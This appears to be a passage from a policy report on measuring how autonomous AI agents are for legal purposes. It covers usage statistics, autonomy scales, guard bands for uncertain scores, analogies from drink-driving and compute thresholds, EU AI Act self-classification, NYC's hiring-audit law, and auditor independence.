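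Claude Opus 4.7, the best agent in the July 2026 study, succeeded on 48.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8%, and on 78.1% when the researchers gave it the missing information. Much of its failure therefore came from not getting that information from the user. As in Everitt and colleagues' tests of goal-directedness, the comparison helps to separate what an agent can do from what it does. An assessor could run the payment agent twice on the same invoices, once with every relevant fact and once with a clerk who answers only when asked.

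### What usage records add

Researchers decide what to leave out of the instructions in a controlled test, but in real use that depends on the user. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that people hired to pass on complete instructions through a chat conveyed everything only 34% of the time.

Records of real use show how much people leave to an agent and how closely they supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with customers' own agents. In Claude Code, the agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds after a user's prompt before stopping. At the 99.9th percentile, this time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that model capability wasn't the only cause.

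Supervision changed with experience. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Many had probably switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in, so an assessor who looked only at approvals would wrongly conclude that they had stopped supervising.

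Run length is a weak measure of underspecification. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and a precise instruction can set off a long run. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, novices' prompts led to about five actions each and experts' prompts to about twelve. The study identified experts partly by the precision of their directions.

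The same study has a measure closer to the concept. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. For the payment agent, this measure would distinguish a clerk who chooses which suppliers to pay from one who leaves that choice to the software. But the study covers only interactive sessions, so it leaves out agents that run unattended overnight.

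A provider's default settings can also change these figures. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. On 14 August 2026 the company made automatic review the default for new sessions on several plans. Software now checks each action and blocks the risky ones, so the share of actions that no person approves could rise sharply without users giving vaguer instructions. An assessor would also have to distinguish actions checked by software from unchecked actions.

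### Why usage records are awkward for the law

No test before release can show how a firm's employees will behave once they trust an agent. Anthropic argues that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises, and that evaluations before deployment can't fully describe it. This is a good reason to collect usage records, but they are hard to use for classifying a product because a provider couldn't learn from them on launch day whether a duty applied.

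The figures also depend on who uses the product. Claude Code's longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, and Anthropic suspects one reason was that many new users had joined. If a legal duty depended on typical run length, a vendor could fall below the threshold by attracting beginners, even if its experienced customers used the product as before.

Providers usually hold the records but see only part of what happens. Anthropic can't reliably link the separate requests from a customer's own agent into one session, or see whether a person reviews the result later. It had Claude rate individual tool calls for autonomy from 1 to 10, using general judgement instead of fixed criteria for each level. Automated cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 and retrieving patients' records averaged 3.2, but Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real. It treats the scores as comparisons,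 not precise measurements.

Outsiders can sometimes get similar data. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* measures turn length by combining Claude Code activity data with signals from GitHub. The clerk's firm could also log how often the clerk rejects a payment or interrupts the agent. If the firm has a duty to supervise, the measure's dependence on users is no longer a defect, because the firm chooses and trains the people who supervise.

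### Acting without an instruction

Most of these records start with a prompt, so they give little evidence of whether an agent would act without one. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* addresses this by giving each system two scores from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions, one for periods when a user has engaged it and one for idle periods. The dimensions are cognitive autonomy, temporal persistence (memory and continuity between sessions), environmental agency, social agency, creative agency, self-awareness and goal formation.

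In idle periods, a system earns a 2 for scheduled work and a 3 for responding to an outside event in a way that adapts to the circumstances. A score above 3 requires passing the Idle-Gap Test, in which the assessor removes every trigger, including prompts, schedules and outside events, and the system must still do something.

The average scores of the six systems were:

| System | Engaged | Idle |
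|---|---|---|
| Airi, a companion program | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Claude Code, Manus and Hermes do a good deal on their own during a task, but their actions between tasks are scheduled. Only Airi passed the Idle-Gap Test.

These scores are weak evidence because the scale's only assessor so far is Airi's developer, who has a conflict of interest. The comparison is also uneven, because Airi's scores come from about eleven months of direct interaction, while those of the other five come mainly from documents. The paper discloses this and calls the scores provisional. It also warns that the averages treat the steps between levels as equal, though nobody has established that they are.

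Airi's result also depends on what counts as a trigger. All software needs something to start it, and Airi uses a timer and signals from its internal state. The scale doesn't count a timer as a trigger if the timer only provides computing time, the content of the activity comes from the system's internal state, and that content can't be predicted from the timer's rule. Posting a quotation every hour therefore counts as scheduled work, but running at regular intervals to raise whatever the internal state produces does not.

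Assessors could easily disagree about that distinction. If a developer prompted a language model every hour to do whatever seemed useful, its output would be hard to predict, but an hourly prompt looks very much like a schedule. The paper accepts that an assessor who rejected the distinction would cap the affected idle scores at 2. If all six of Airi's idle scores of 4 fell to 2, its average would drop from 3.86 to 2.14, not far above Hermes's.

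The payment agent would fail the Idle-Gap Test because it does nothing without its nightly schedule. Yet it can still send money to the wrong company overnight, when no one is supervising it. If the firm started it whenever an invoice arrived instead of every night, some of its idle scores could rise from 2 to 3, even though it would make the same payments. The test therefore measures something other than the lack of supervision that makes this agent risky.

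A narrower version could still help an inspector, who would list everything that can start the agent, switch each item off in a test environment, and check the logs for actions that can't be traced to any of them. The test would have to run long enough, because an agent that acts once a month would look dormant in most week-long tests.

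## Turning an uncertain score into a legal decision

Ratings, inventories and behavioural tests all leave some doubt about how agentic a system is, but the firm needs to know whether it has a duty. Suppose a statute applied to every system that scored at least 60 out of 100 for agenticness, and the payment agent scored 63. No law appears to work this way yet, so the scores and error rates in the worked examples are illustrative.

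### A score of 63 and a threshold of 60

Another assessor following the same procedure might give the payment agent 58 or 67. If many assessors repeated the procedure, the average of their results could serve as the agent's true score. This example assumes that the results follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around that average, with a standard deviation of 5 points (the standard error), and that the regulator has no prior information about the agent. A score of 63 is then 0.6 standard errors above the threshold of 60, so there is about a 27% chance that the true score is below 60 and the duty shouldn't apply.

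To be 95% confident that the true score is at least 60, the regulator would need a measured score 1.645 standard errors above the threshold:

60 + 1.645 × 5 ≈ 68

For 99.9% confidence it would need about 75. The margin between the threshold and the score at which the regulator acts is a *guard band*.

A guard band above the threshold of 60 benefits companies, because the regulator has to prove its case before it imposes the duty. It leaves the public less protected, since a system with a true score of 65 should have the duty, but about three times in four it would score below 68 and escape it. A guard band below the threshold benefits the people whom an agent might harm. If a firm had to show with 95% confidence that its system was below 60, it would need a score under about 52, and a system with a true score of 55 would be given the duty about three times in four even though it shouldn't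 have it.

When a system scores between 52 and 68, neither the regulator nor the firm can prove its case with 95% confidence. The result then depends on who has the burden of proof, so the statute has to assign that burden.

*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), also known as JCGM 106, is a standard engineering guide to this problem, published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology. It explains that without a guard band, which is a margin between the limit and the cutoff used for decisions, the chance of a wrong decision can reach 50% for a measurement very close to the limit. Moving the cutoff makes one kind of mistake less likely but the other more likely. The guide treats the choice of cutoff as a business or policy decision, which statistics can inform but not settle.

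Prior information can change the answer considerably. Suppose the regulator knew from earlier assessments that true scores average 45, with a standard deviation of 10. Combining this with the measurement would lower the best estimate for the payment agent to 59.4 and raise the chance that its true score is below 60 from 27% to about 55%. If few systems truly score above 60, measurement error accounts for a larger share of the scores just over it. But a firm might fairly object if the regulator used the same reasoning to raise the estimate for the firm's agent because other companies' payment agents score high. A statute should therefore specify whether assessors may use prior information.

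A guard band also covers only errors that vary from one assessment to the next, not a flaw in the scale that affects every assessor the same way. OIML assumes that whoever takes the measurement has already corrected for every significant systematic error they know of.

### Why more raters help only so far

The standard error of 5 might have two sources. Suppose different raters' scores for the same agent vary with a standard deviation of 4, and scores vary by 3 between configurations that the law treats as equivalent, such as two minor releases of the same model. If the two sources are independent, their squares add up:

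√(4² + 3²) = 5

Averaging the scores of four raters divides the raters' variance by four but leaves the variation between configurations unchanged, because all four raters have looked at the same one:

√(4²/4 + 3²) ≈ 3.6

| Assessment | Standard error | Score needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, one configuration | 5.0 | 68.2 |
| Four raters, one configuration | 3.6 | 65.9 |
| Unlimited raters, one configuration | 3.0 | 64.9 |
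| Four raters, each scoring the same four configurations | 2.5 | 64.1 |

The payment agent's score of 63 falls short in every row. A regulator would do better to hire four raters and have them score several configurations than to spend its whole budget on extra raters.

If the duty concerns only the configuration the firm runs, variation between configurations isn't an error, because the assessor has scored the right one. With four raters, the standard error then falls to 2 and the 95% line to 63.3. This is another reason to give deployers the duties about unattended payments, because the law can then define more exactly what the assessor must score.

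These calculations assume that raters make their mistakes independently, which they won't if they all receive the same incomplete evidence file.

### Screening a thousand systems

An assessment that is right about most systems can still be wrong about most of the systems it flags. Suppose a regulator assesses 1,000 systems, of which 100 are above the threshold, and the assessment correctly classifies 85% of the systems on each side. It would flag 85 systems correctly and 135 wrongly.

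| | Truly above | Truly below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 135 | 220 |
| Cleared | 15 | 765 | 780 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The assessment flags 220 systems, 135 of them wrongly, and misses 15 that it should have flagged. A flagged system therefore has about a 61% chance of being below the threshold, even though the regulator can truthfully call the assessment 85% accurate. Clearances are much more reliable, since 765 of 780 (98%) are correct.

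The result depends mostly on how rare systems above the threshold are. If 500 of the 1,000 were above it, the same assessment would flag 500 systems, and only 75 of those flags (15%) would be wrong. A regulator therefore needs a rough idea of what share of systems is above the threshold before it can estimate how many of its flags are wrong.

A second assessment of the 220 flagged systems would reduce the share of wrong flags. If it were also 85% accurate and its errors were independent of the first assessment's, it would again flag about 72 systems above the threshold and 20 below it, so 22% of the remaining flags would be wrong. But the number of systems above the threshold that were missed would rise from 15 to about 28. The improvement would be smaller if both assessments relied on the same misleading settings.

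Applying the same 85% to every system is a simplification, because assessors often misjudge systems near the threshold but seldom misjudge clear cases such as a spell-checker. OIML notes that wrong decisions are rarer when few items are close to the limit.

### Combining separate properties

Agenticness has several components, so a statute with a single threshold needs a rule for combining their scores. The regulator could add the scores, use the lowest, or impose the duty if any one component reaches a certain level.

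The ten applications that Cihon and colleagues scored on five attributes show how much this choice can matter. Suppose a regulator converted the scores into points, with 0 for lower autonomy, 1 for middle and 2 for higher. Four of the applications would then have these scores:

| Application | Actions | Environment | Orchestration | Human in the loop | Observability | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
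| Letta | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-Academic | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| AutoTx | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| GraphRag_Ollama | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If the duty began at a sum of 7, it would apply to Letta and GPT-Academic but not to AutoTx. If it required at least 1 point on every attribute, it would apply to AutoTx but not to the other three systems. Letta would be exempt under that rule only because its users can see what it is doing. If any single score of 2 were enough, the duty would apply to every system except GraphRag_Ollama.

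The sum is also higher for GPT-Academic, which always consults its user, than for AutoTx, which never does. GPT-Academic's free access to code and the internet outweighs the consultation. This would make sense only if a person's approval and a restricted environment were interchangeable safeguards.

Measurement error also affects the rules differently. Suppose an assessor has a 10% chance of wrongly giving the top score on each of five properties, and the errors are independent. Under an any-one rule, a system that deserves no top scores would still have a 41% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.9⁵). Under a lowest-score rule, a system that qualifies on all five properties, with an independent 10% chance of an underestimate on each, would have the same 41% chance of being wrongly excluded. Errors partly cancel in a sum, so the total is steadier than the individual scores, though it may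 still measure the wrong thing.

*AgentStripes*, the maturity scale for released agents, combines these methods. Naik and colleagues calculate a weighted sum, then cap the level if an essential safeguard is missing or unproven. In their worked example, an invented agent scores 51.25 out of 100, enough for four stripes, but gets only two because nobody has shown its safety behaviour in actual runs. When they applied the scale to real repositories, the requirements for each level, not the weights, determined the results. Legislators might reverse this structure by counting the score only if an agent has some basic power, such as making payments.

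The right rule depends on how the harm arises. A rule that covers any system with at least one listed property suits properties that are each dangerous alone. Unattended mistakes are dangerous when the agent can do something hard to reverse and nobody approves it first. A rule that requires only those two properties would cover the payment agent but not the chat assistant or a legislation scanner that only posts briefings. It wouldn't also set minimums for the agent's curiosity, persistence or dashboards.

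### Breath tests and speed cameras

Road traffic law has dealt with imprecise measurements for decades. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic* guidance for England and Wales, the legal limit for drivers is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, but prosecutors don't charge drivers with exceeding it if the reading is below 40. This guard band above the limit benefits drivers.

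The Home Office (1983) explained the margin in a circular to the courts. Before and after analysing a driver's breath, the machine tests a simulated sample that should read 35, and it passes if the reading is between 32 and 38. Because a machine could read somewhat high and still pass, the police would not proceed on results below 40. The Home Office wanted to ensure that everyone prosecuted was really over the limit.

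The driver also gives two breath specimens, and the law uses the lower reading. A statute could likewise use the lower of two assessors' agenticness scores. If the assessors are independent and each score has a standard error of 5, the lower score would on average be about 2.8 points below the true score, so this would favour companies even without an explicit guard band.

Scotland shows that such margins are policy choices. In 2014 it reduced its breath limit to 22 micrograms, and the Crown restricted its policy of not prosecuting marginal cases. The Law Society of Scotland's *Crown cuts drink drive margin of error as new limits come in* (2014) reports that the old policy existed partly to avoid regular disputes over test accuracy. Prosecutors kept discretion over borderline cases, and drivers with a reading of up to 31 could still replace the breath sample with blood or urine. Where a more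 accurate second test exists, it can partly replace a guard band.

Speed enforcement in the UK combines a margin with graduated consequences. Hatton (2025), in *Guidance on the Enforcement and Disposal of Speeding Offences (2025)*, written for the National Police Chiefs' Council, states that approved devices may overstate a driver's speed by at most 2 mph, or 3% above 66 mph. The recommended thresholds include:

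| Speed limit | Limit plus device tolerance | Course or fixed penalty from | Court summons from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 32 mph | 35 mph | 50 mph |
| 50 mph | 52 mph | 57 mph | 76 mph |
| 70 mph | 73 mph | 79 mph | 96 mph |

On a 30 mph road, the device's error accounts for only 2 mph of the 5 mph margin drivers normally get before they face a course or a fine. Hatton acknowledges that publishing the thresholds has created a "pseudo speed limit", because many drivers know they are unlikely to face action below them. Police forces may still prosecute at lower speeds. An agenticness guard band would probably have the same effect, with companies treating 68 as the real threshold.

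New Zealand Police, by contrast, calibrate their devices every year and record the measurement uncertainty, but apply no tolerance for it when they enforce speed limits. Drivers near the limit therefore bear more of the risk of a wrong reading.

OIML shows how to calculate a margin from a chosen level of confidence. If a radar's standard uncertainty is 2% of the speed and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h, they should act only when the radar reads about 107 km/h or more. In another example, a laboratory screens animal products for the steroid nandrolone, which has a limit of 2.00 micrograms per litre. A result of at least 2.37 gives 95% confidence that the sample exceeds the limit. This lower standard of proof is acceptable because a suspicious result leads to a confirmation test, not straight to a penalty.

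The nandrolone laboratory found its error by adding a known amount of the steroid to ten clean samples and measuring them. Assessors of agenticness can't do this yet, because there is no reference agent whose true score everybody accepts. As a substitute, a regulator could have a large panel score a few fixed configurations of a payment agent, then ask every assessor to score the same configurations before assessing real systems. This would resemble the breath machine's calibration check. It would detect an unusually strict or lenient assessor, but it couldn't show that the panel's scores were right.

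OIML's procedures are for a single quantity with an essentially unique true value, such as alcohol concentration. Agenticness is not such a quantity, because two reasonable people could weight autonomy and directness of impact differently without either making a measurement error. A statute could avoid this problem by defining the score as the average result of a prescribed procedure. The guard band would then have a clear meaning, but a court could still find that the procedure measured the wrong thing.

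### Training compute as a legal measure

Training compute comes closer to the breath test. The European Commission (2025) explains how to estimate it in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For some large language models, a good approximation is

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a 400-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25.

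The Commission accepts any estimation method that the provider judges accurate to within 30% of its estimate. For this model, the true figure could therefore be between about 6.7 × 10^24 and 1.25 × 10^25, a range that includes the threshold. The guidance requires providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, but it sets no guard band.

Deciding what counts as training compute can matter more than the arithmetic. A developer that generates 100 private synthetic samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. The developer need not count compute used for publicly accessible synthetic data, safety evaluations or failed experiments, or for training a larger model whose outputs teach a smaller one. Without these rules, two honest engineers would probably disagree by far more than 30%. The measure seems objective in large part because a regulator wrote these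 rules, and a regulator could write similar ones for approval steps and tool permissions.

As Heim and Koessler acknowledged, compute is a much weaker guide to risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using it alone, partly because it doesn't reflect how people distribute and adopt a model. Compute also can't distinguish the firm's two systems, since both use the same model.

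The relationship between compute and capability also changes quickly. *The Closing Window* (2026) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, matching the capability of a model that needed 10^25 operations would take between about 1.7 × 10^23 and 3.3 × 10^24 operations a year later. A fixed threshold would remain just as easy to apply, but it would correspond to a higher level of capability each year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that giving a model more compute while it runs can greatly change its risk profile without any extra training. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold regimes it surveyed attaches an obligation to the compute a model uses while running.

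Researchers still disagree about whether and how to use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes one camp that supports well-designed thresholds, another that would avoid them, and a third that would combine them with closer proxies for risk. It also notes that usage statistics can track risk well but may be hard to obtain. Agenticness scores are currently not very repeatable, and nobody has shown that higher scores predict more harm.

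### Matching precision to the consequence

The amount of certainty a regulator needs depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *F* be the cost of imposing a duty wrongly and *M* the cost of wrongly failing to impose it. A regulator that wants to minimise the expected cost should impose the duty when the probability that the system is above the threshold exceeds

*F* / (*F* + *M*)

If an unnecessary registration costs €500 and a missed one costs €5,000, a system should register when the probability that it is over the threshold exceeds about 9%. With a threshold of 60 and a standard error of 5, that means every system that scored more than about 53. Wrongly refusing a licence might put a company out of business. Requiring 95% confidence before refusing treats a wrongful refusal as 19 times as bad as a wrongful approval. People will dispute how bad each mistake is, but stating the estimates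 is more honest than adopting 95% out of habit.

Registration and documentation can therefore tolerate many errors. In the example of 1,000 systems, if the regulator only required the 220 flagged firms to file a description of their agents, the 135 mistakes would lead to some unnecessary paperwork, whereas prohibiting all 220 systems would shut down 135 lawful products. But even light duties can become expensive if customers avoid registered products or insurers raise their premiums, which would push *F* above €500.

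Graduated duties work only if the thresholds between them are far apart compared with the measurement error. Suppose registration began at a score of 60 and independent testing at 65. A system with a true score of 62.5 should only have to register, but with a standard error of 5, its measured score would fall in the registration band only 38% of the time. If independent testing began at 80 instead, a system with a true score of 70, the middle of the wider band, would be classified correctly about 95% of the time.

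Several proposals for international AI agreements already leave a wide gap between the thresholds for oversight and prohibition. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that two proposals would require licensing or monitoring above 10^25 operations and prohibit training above 10^27, while a third uses 10^22 and 10^24. Because the thresholds are a hundredfold apart, a 30% error in an estimate might change whether a developer near the lower one needs a licence, but it could hardly put that developer's model above the upper one. The proposals still disagree a thousandfold about where prohibition should begin, and better measurement won't resolve that.

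Breaching a duty with mild requirements may still bring a severe fine. Suppose the firm decides that its agent is below 60 and doesn't register it, and a regulator's assessor later scores it at 63. The regulator was free to require registration on weak evidence, but fining the firm would punish it for a disagreement that could easily be measurement error. It would be fairer for the regulator to notify the firm that it must register, and to fine it only if it ignores the notice. The exception would be a firm that hid or lied about its settings.

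The European Commission recognised in 2025 that outside evaluators' methods might be inconsistent at first, and said it planned to take this into account when enforcing the rules for general-purpose models.

### Facts, presumptions and designation

A legislator could avoid using a score by listing the facts that trigger a duty. For example, a duty might apply to any agent that can send more than €1,000 to an outside account without a person's prior approval. The agent's permission inventory would show whether the duty applied.

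A list of facts has weaknesses too. The €1,000 limit is somewhat arbitrary, and the rule wouldn't cover an agent that deletes customer records. A formal approval step can also hide a lack of real review, as when the clerk signs forty batches in two minutes. A score can reflect such habits and unexpected combinations of properties, but only through the judgements on which assessors agree least. A list therefore seems the better default where a legislator can name the harmful action.

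British driving law combines numerical limits with a broader offence of being unfit to drive. The Crown Prosecution Service advises that a driver whose drug level is under the limit can still be charged with this offence if there is enough evidence of impairment. A law on agents could similarly combine a precise list with a general duty to supervise any agent that shows signs of acting harmfully. British law also makes it an offence to refuse to give a specimen without a reasonable excuse. An equivalent rule for agents would stop firms from benefiting when they withhold logs that an assessor needs to reach a conclusion.

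A rebuttable presumption uses a simple measure for the initial decision and lets the company challenge the result. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes one based on training compute. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has reached or will reach 10^25 operations. It can then argue that the model's capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models. If the Commission agrees, the additional duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model reached the threshold. The provider therefore bears most of the burden of uncertainty while the Commission decides.

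Presumptions are useful because the company usually has the best evidence. If four-fifths of the 135 wrongly flagged companies could rebut the presumption, only 27 wrong classifications would remain. But all 135 would have to pay for a challenge, which is easier for a large bank than for a small accounting firm. The law would also have to specify what evidence is enough. For the accounting firm, proof that its bank rejects unapproved transfers would settle the matter. Accepting a second uncertain agenticness score as a rebuttal would mostly favor companies that can afford more assessments.

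Unlike a presumption, case-by-case designation can cover the 15 systems that the assessment missed, because it lets an authority impose duties on a system below the threshold, as the Commission can under Annex XIII. Officials can also consider evidence that a formula would leave out, such as a near miss at one company. But companies find designations harder to predict, and officials can examine a few dozen models much more thoroughly than thousands of office deployments. For ordinary payment agents, designation would have to remain an exception, and the authority would have to publish its reasons so that other firms could judge whether their own systems might be designated.

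A workable law could presume that the firm must supervise the payment agent because the agent can make irreversible payments without approval. The firm could rebut this by showing that its bank holds every transfer for a day, during which a clerk reviews it and can cancel it. The regulator could still use the score of 63 to help decide which firms to inspect first, since a mistake there would waste only an inspector's afternoon.

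## Who should measure: providers, deployers, independent assessors or regulators

Somebody has to check whether the bank holds each of the firm's transfers for a day. The firm could find out with one phone call, but it also gains the most from a favourable answer, which would save it the cost of supervising its agent. An outsider has less reason to prefer one answer but would have to spend more to find out.

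| Party | What it can see | What measuring costs | What it gains from a low score | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider (the agent's vendor) | The scaffold, the default settings and its own tests, but often neither the model's weights nor how customers use the product | Moderate, since one assessment covers every customer | Fewer duties | A regulator, if it asks for the file |
| Deployer (the firm) | Its own prompt, permissions, bank limits and logs | Little for settings, a lot for behavioural tests | No duty to supervise, so fewer clerks | Often nobody, until something goes wrong |
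| Independent assessor | Whatever the client or the law lets it see | A lot, since it has to learn an unfamiliar system | Repeat business, if the client chooses and pays | A regulator or licensing body, if there is one |
| Regulator | Whatever its powers and staff can obtain | A lot, and taxpayers usually pay | No money, but less work and fewer disputes | Courts and public auditors |

Vendors sometimes want a high score because autonomy helps sell their products. A vendor might therefore call the same product hands-free in its advertising and closely supervised in its legal filings.

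### An agent with several makers

No single party can see the whole payment agent, as with agents built on HubSpot's platform. A developer trained the model, a separate vendor wrote the scaffold, and outside suppliers may run some of the tools. The bank sets the transfer limits, and the firm wrote the prompt and the approval rule. Suppose an assessor wants to know how often the agent pays an ambiguous invoice without asking. The vendor can test its scaffold, but not with the firm's prompt and bank limits. The firm can watch its own agent, but it may not notice when the developer replaces the model's weights. The developer knows which version of the model answered, but not whether a clerk reviewed the payment afterwards.

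New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain automated hiring tools for bias every year, but most employers that use such tools lease them from vendors. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's back end and training data. The city could regulate employers within its borders but not vendors based elsewhere.

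A law can make the parties share what they know. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models. It also requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing with the provider on what information and access they will give. An assessor could learn from such documents which model version the payment agent uses, but not how the parts behave together, so somebody still has to run the assembled agent. That is easiest to do at the firm, using a test account at the bank.

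### Self-classification under the AI Act

The AI Act leaves it to the provider to judge whether a system's intended purpose makes it high-risk. Even if the purpose is on the Act's list, Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

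| Condition | Example from hiring |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | It finds duplicate applications |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | It tidies the wording of a recruiter's finished assessment |
| It detects patterns in earlier decisions or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review | It points out that a recruiter marked one applicant more harshly than similar ones |
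| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | It translates applications before a recruiter reads them |

A system that profiles people can't use the exemption. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as someone's performance at work, so a tool that scores applicants would almost certainly be high-risk whichever condition its provider relied on.

Under all four conditions, a person makes the real decision, so autonomy affects the result even though the article doesn't mention it. If the translation tool also began to reject applicants whose papers were incomplete, its work would no longer be merely preparatory. But the provider assesses the tool's intended purpose, and might never learn that a customer had connected the tool to outgoing email.

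A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market and show the document to a national authority on request. It must also register itself and the system in an EU database that is mostly public. In 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping this registration, but the legislators kept it in the 2026 amendments. These duties start on 2 December 2027, along with the other rules for listed uses.

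Nobody has to approve the exemption in advance. If a national authority suspects a wrong classification, it can evaluate the system and order the provider to follow the high-risk rules. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules. This arrangement requires few resources, but a mistaken assessment stands until an authority investigates. Providers also keep much of the control over systems that count as high-risk, because they carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most listed uses, including hiring.

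### When employers decided whether the law applied

Local Law 144 also relies on self-classification, but it doesn't require anyone who decides the law doesn't apply to record that decision. It covers a hiring tool only if the tool replaces human discretion or substantially assists it. Under the city's rules, an employer meets this test if it relies only on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and have different duties, depending on how they described their hiring process.

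The law took effect in July 2023. That autumn, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the documents it requires, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a dedicated job seeker might. Across 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The 267 employers with open jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

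These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was outside the law, might have put the report where the students couldn't find it, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, because an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer owed one. Outsiders would have the same problem if companies privately scored their own agents and had to file only for those above a threshold.

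Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. The law sets no limit on bias, but a bad result could help an applicant or a federal agency bring a case under other laws. American regulators commonly become suspicious when a group's selection rate is below 0.8 times that of the most-selected group. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet people in the audit industry said in a companion study that many, if not most, tools on the market would fail this test. Some auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

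The city didn't make up for these weaknesses. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's auditors found 17.

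The EU's registration rule should prevent some of this confusion. Hiring tools on the EU market will have to appear in the database as either high-risk or exempt, so an authority can pick exempt ones to check and can ask why a known product is missing. But the rule covers only listed uses. The provider of the payment agent probably wouldn't have to register it, so an authority would have no list of similar agents to check.

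### Who chooses and pays the auditor

There is still little public information on third-party testing of agents, and the AI Agent Index found none for 23 of its 30 products. More third-party testing would help only if testers could report unfavorable results without being penalized for it.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to have auditors measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could lose the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of a different arrangement with 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors'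 readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solids such as soot), but the re-measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution.

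The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the re-measurements. Pollution is also easier to re-measure than agenticness. A second team can sample the same chimney, but one honest assessor may rate a payment agent L4 and another rate it L5. But for facts such as the bank's transfer limit, re-measurement would work almost as well as it did in Gujarat.

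For agents, vendors could pay into a fund, and a regulator could randomly assign each vendor an assessor from a list of qualified ones. A fixed fee would remove assessors' reason to please the vendor but would tempt them to do as little work as possible, so the regulator would need the re-measurements too.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent much of 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Although this work didn't measure agenticness, an assessor of agents would have to settle with a vendor the same questions about access and independence.

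Anthropic assessed its own models first, and concluded in a February report that the risk of a catastrophe from them automating research was very low. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion, partly because of later evidence, but found that the report didn't adequately support it. Among other problems, the survey was too small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. An outside reader can find mistakes like these without repeating any measurement.

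The August report had a subtler problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that reports against a threshold can be literally accurate and still mislead, and METR could see the understatement only because it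 had the private version.

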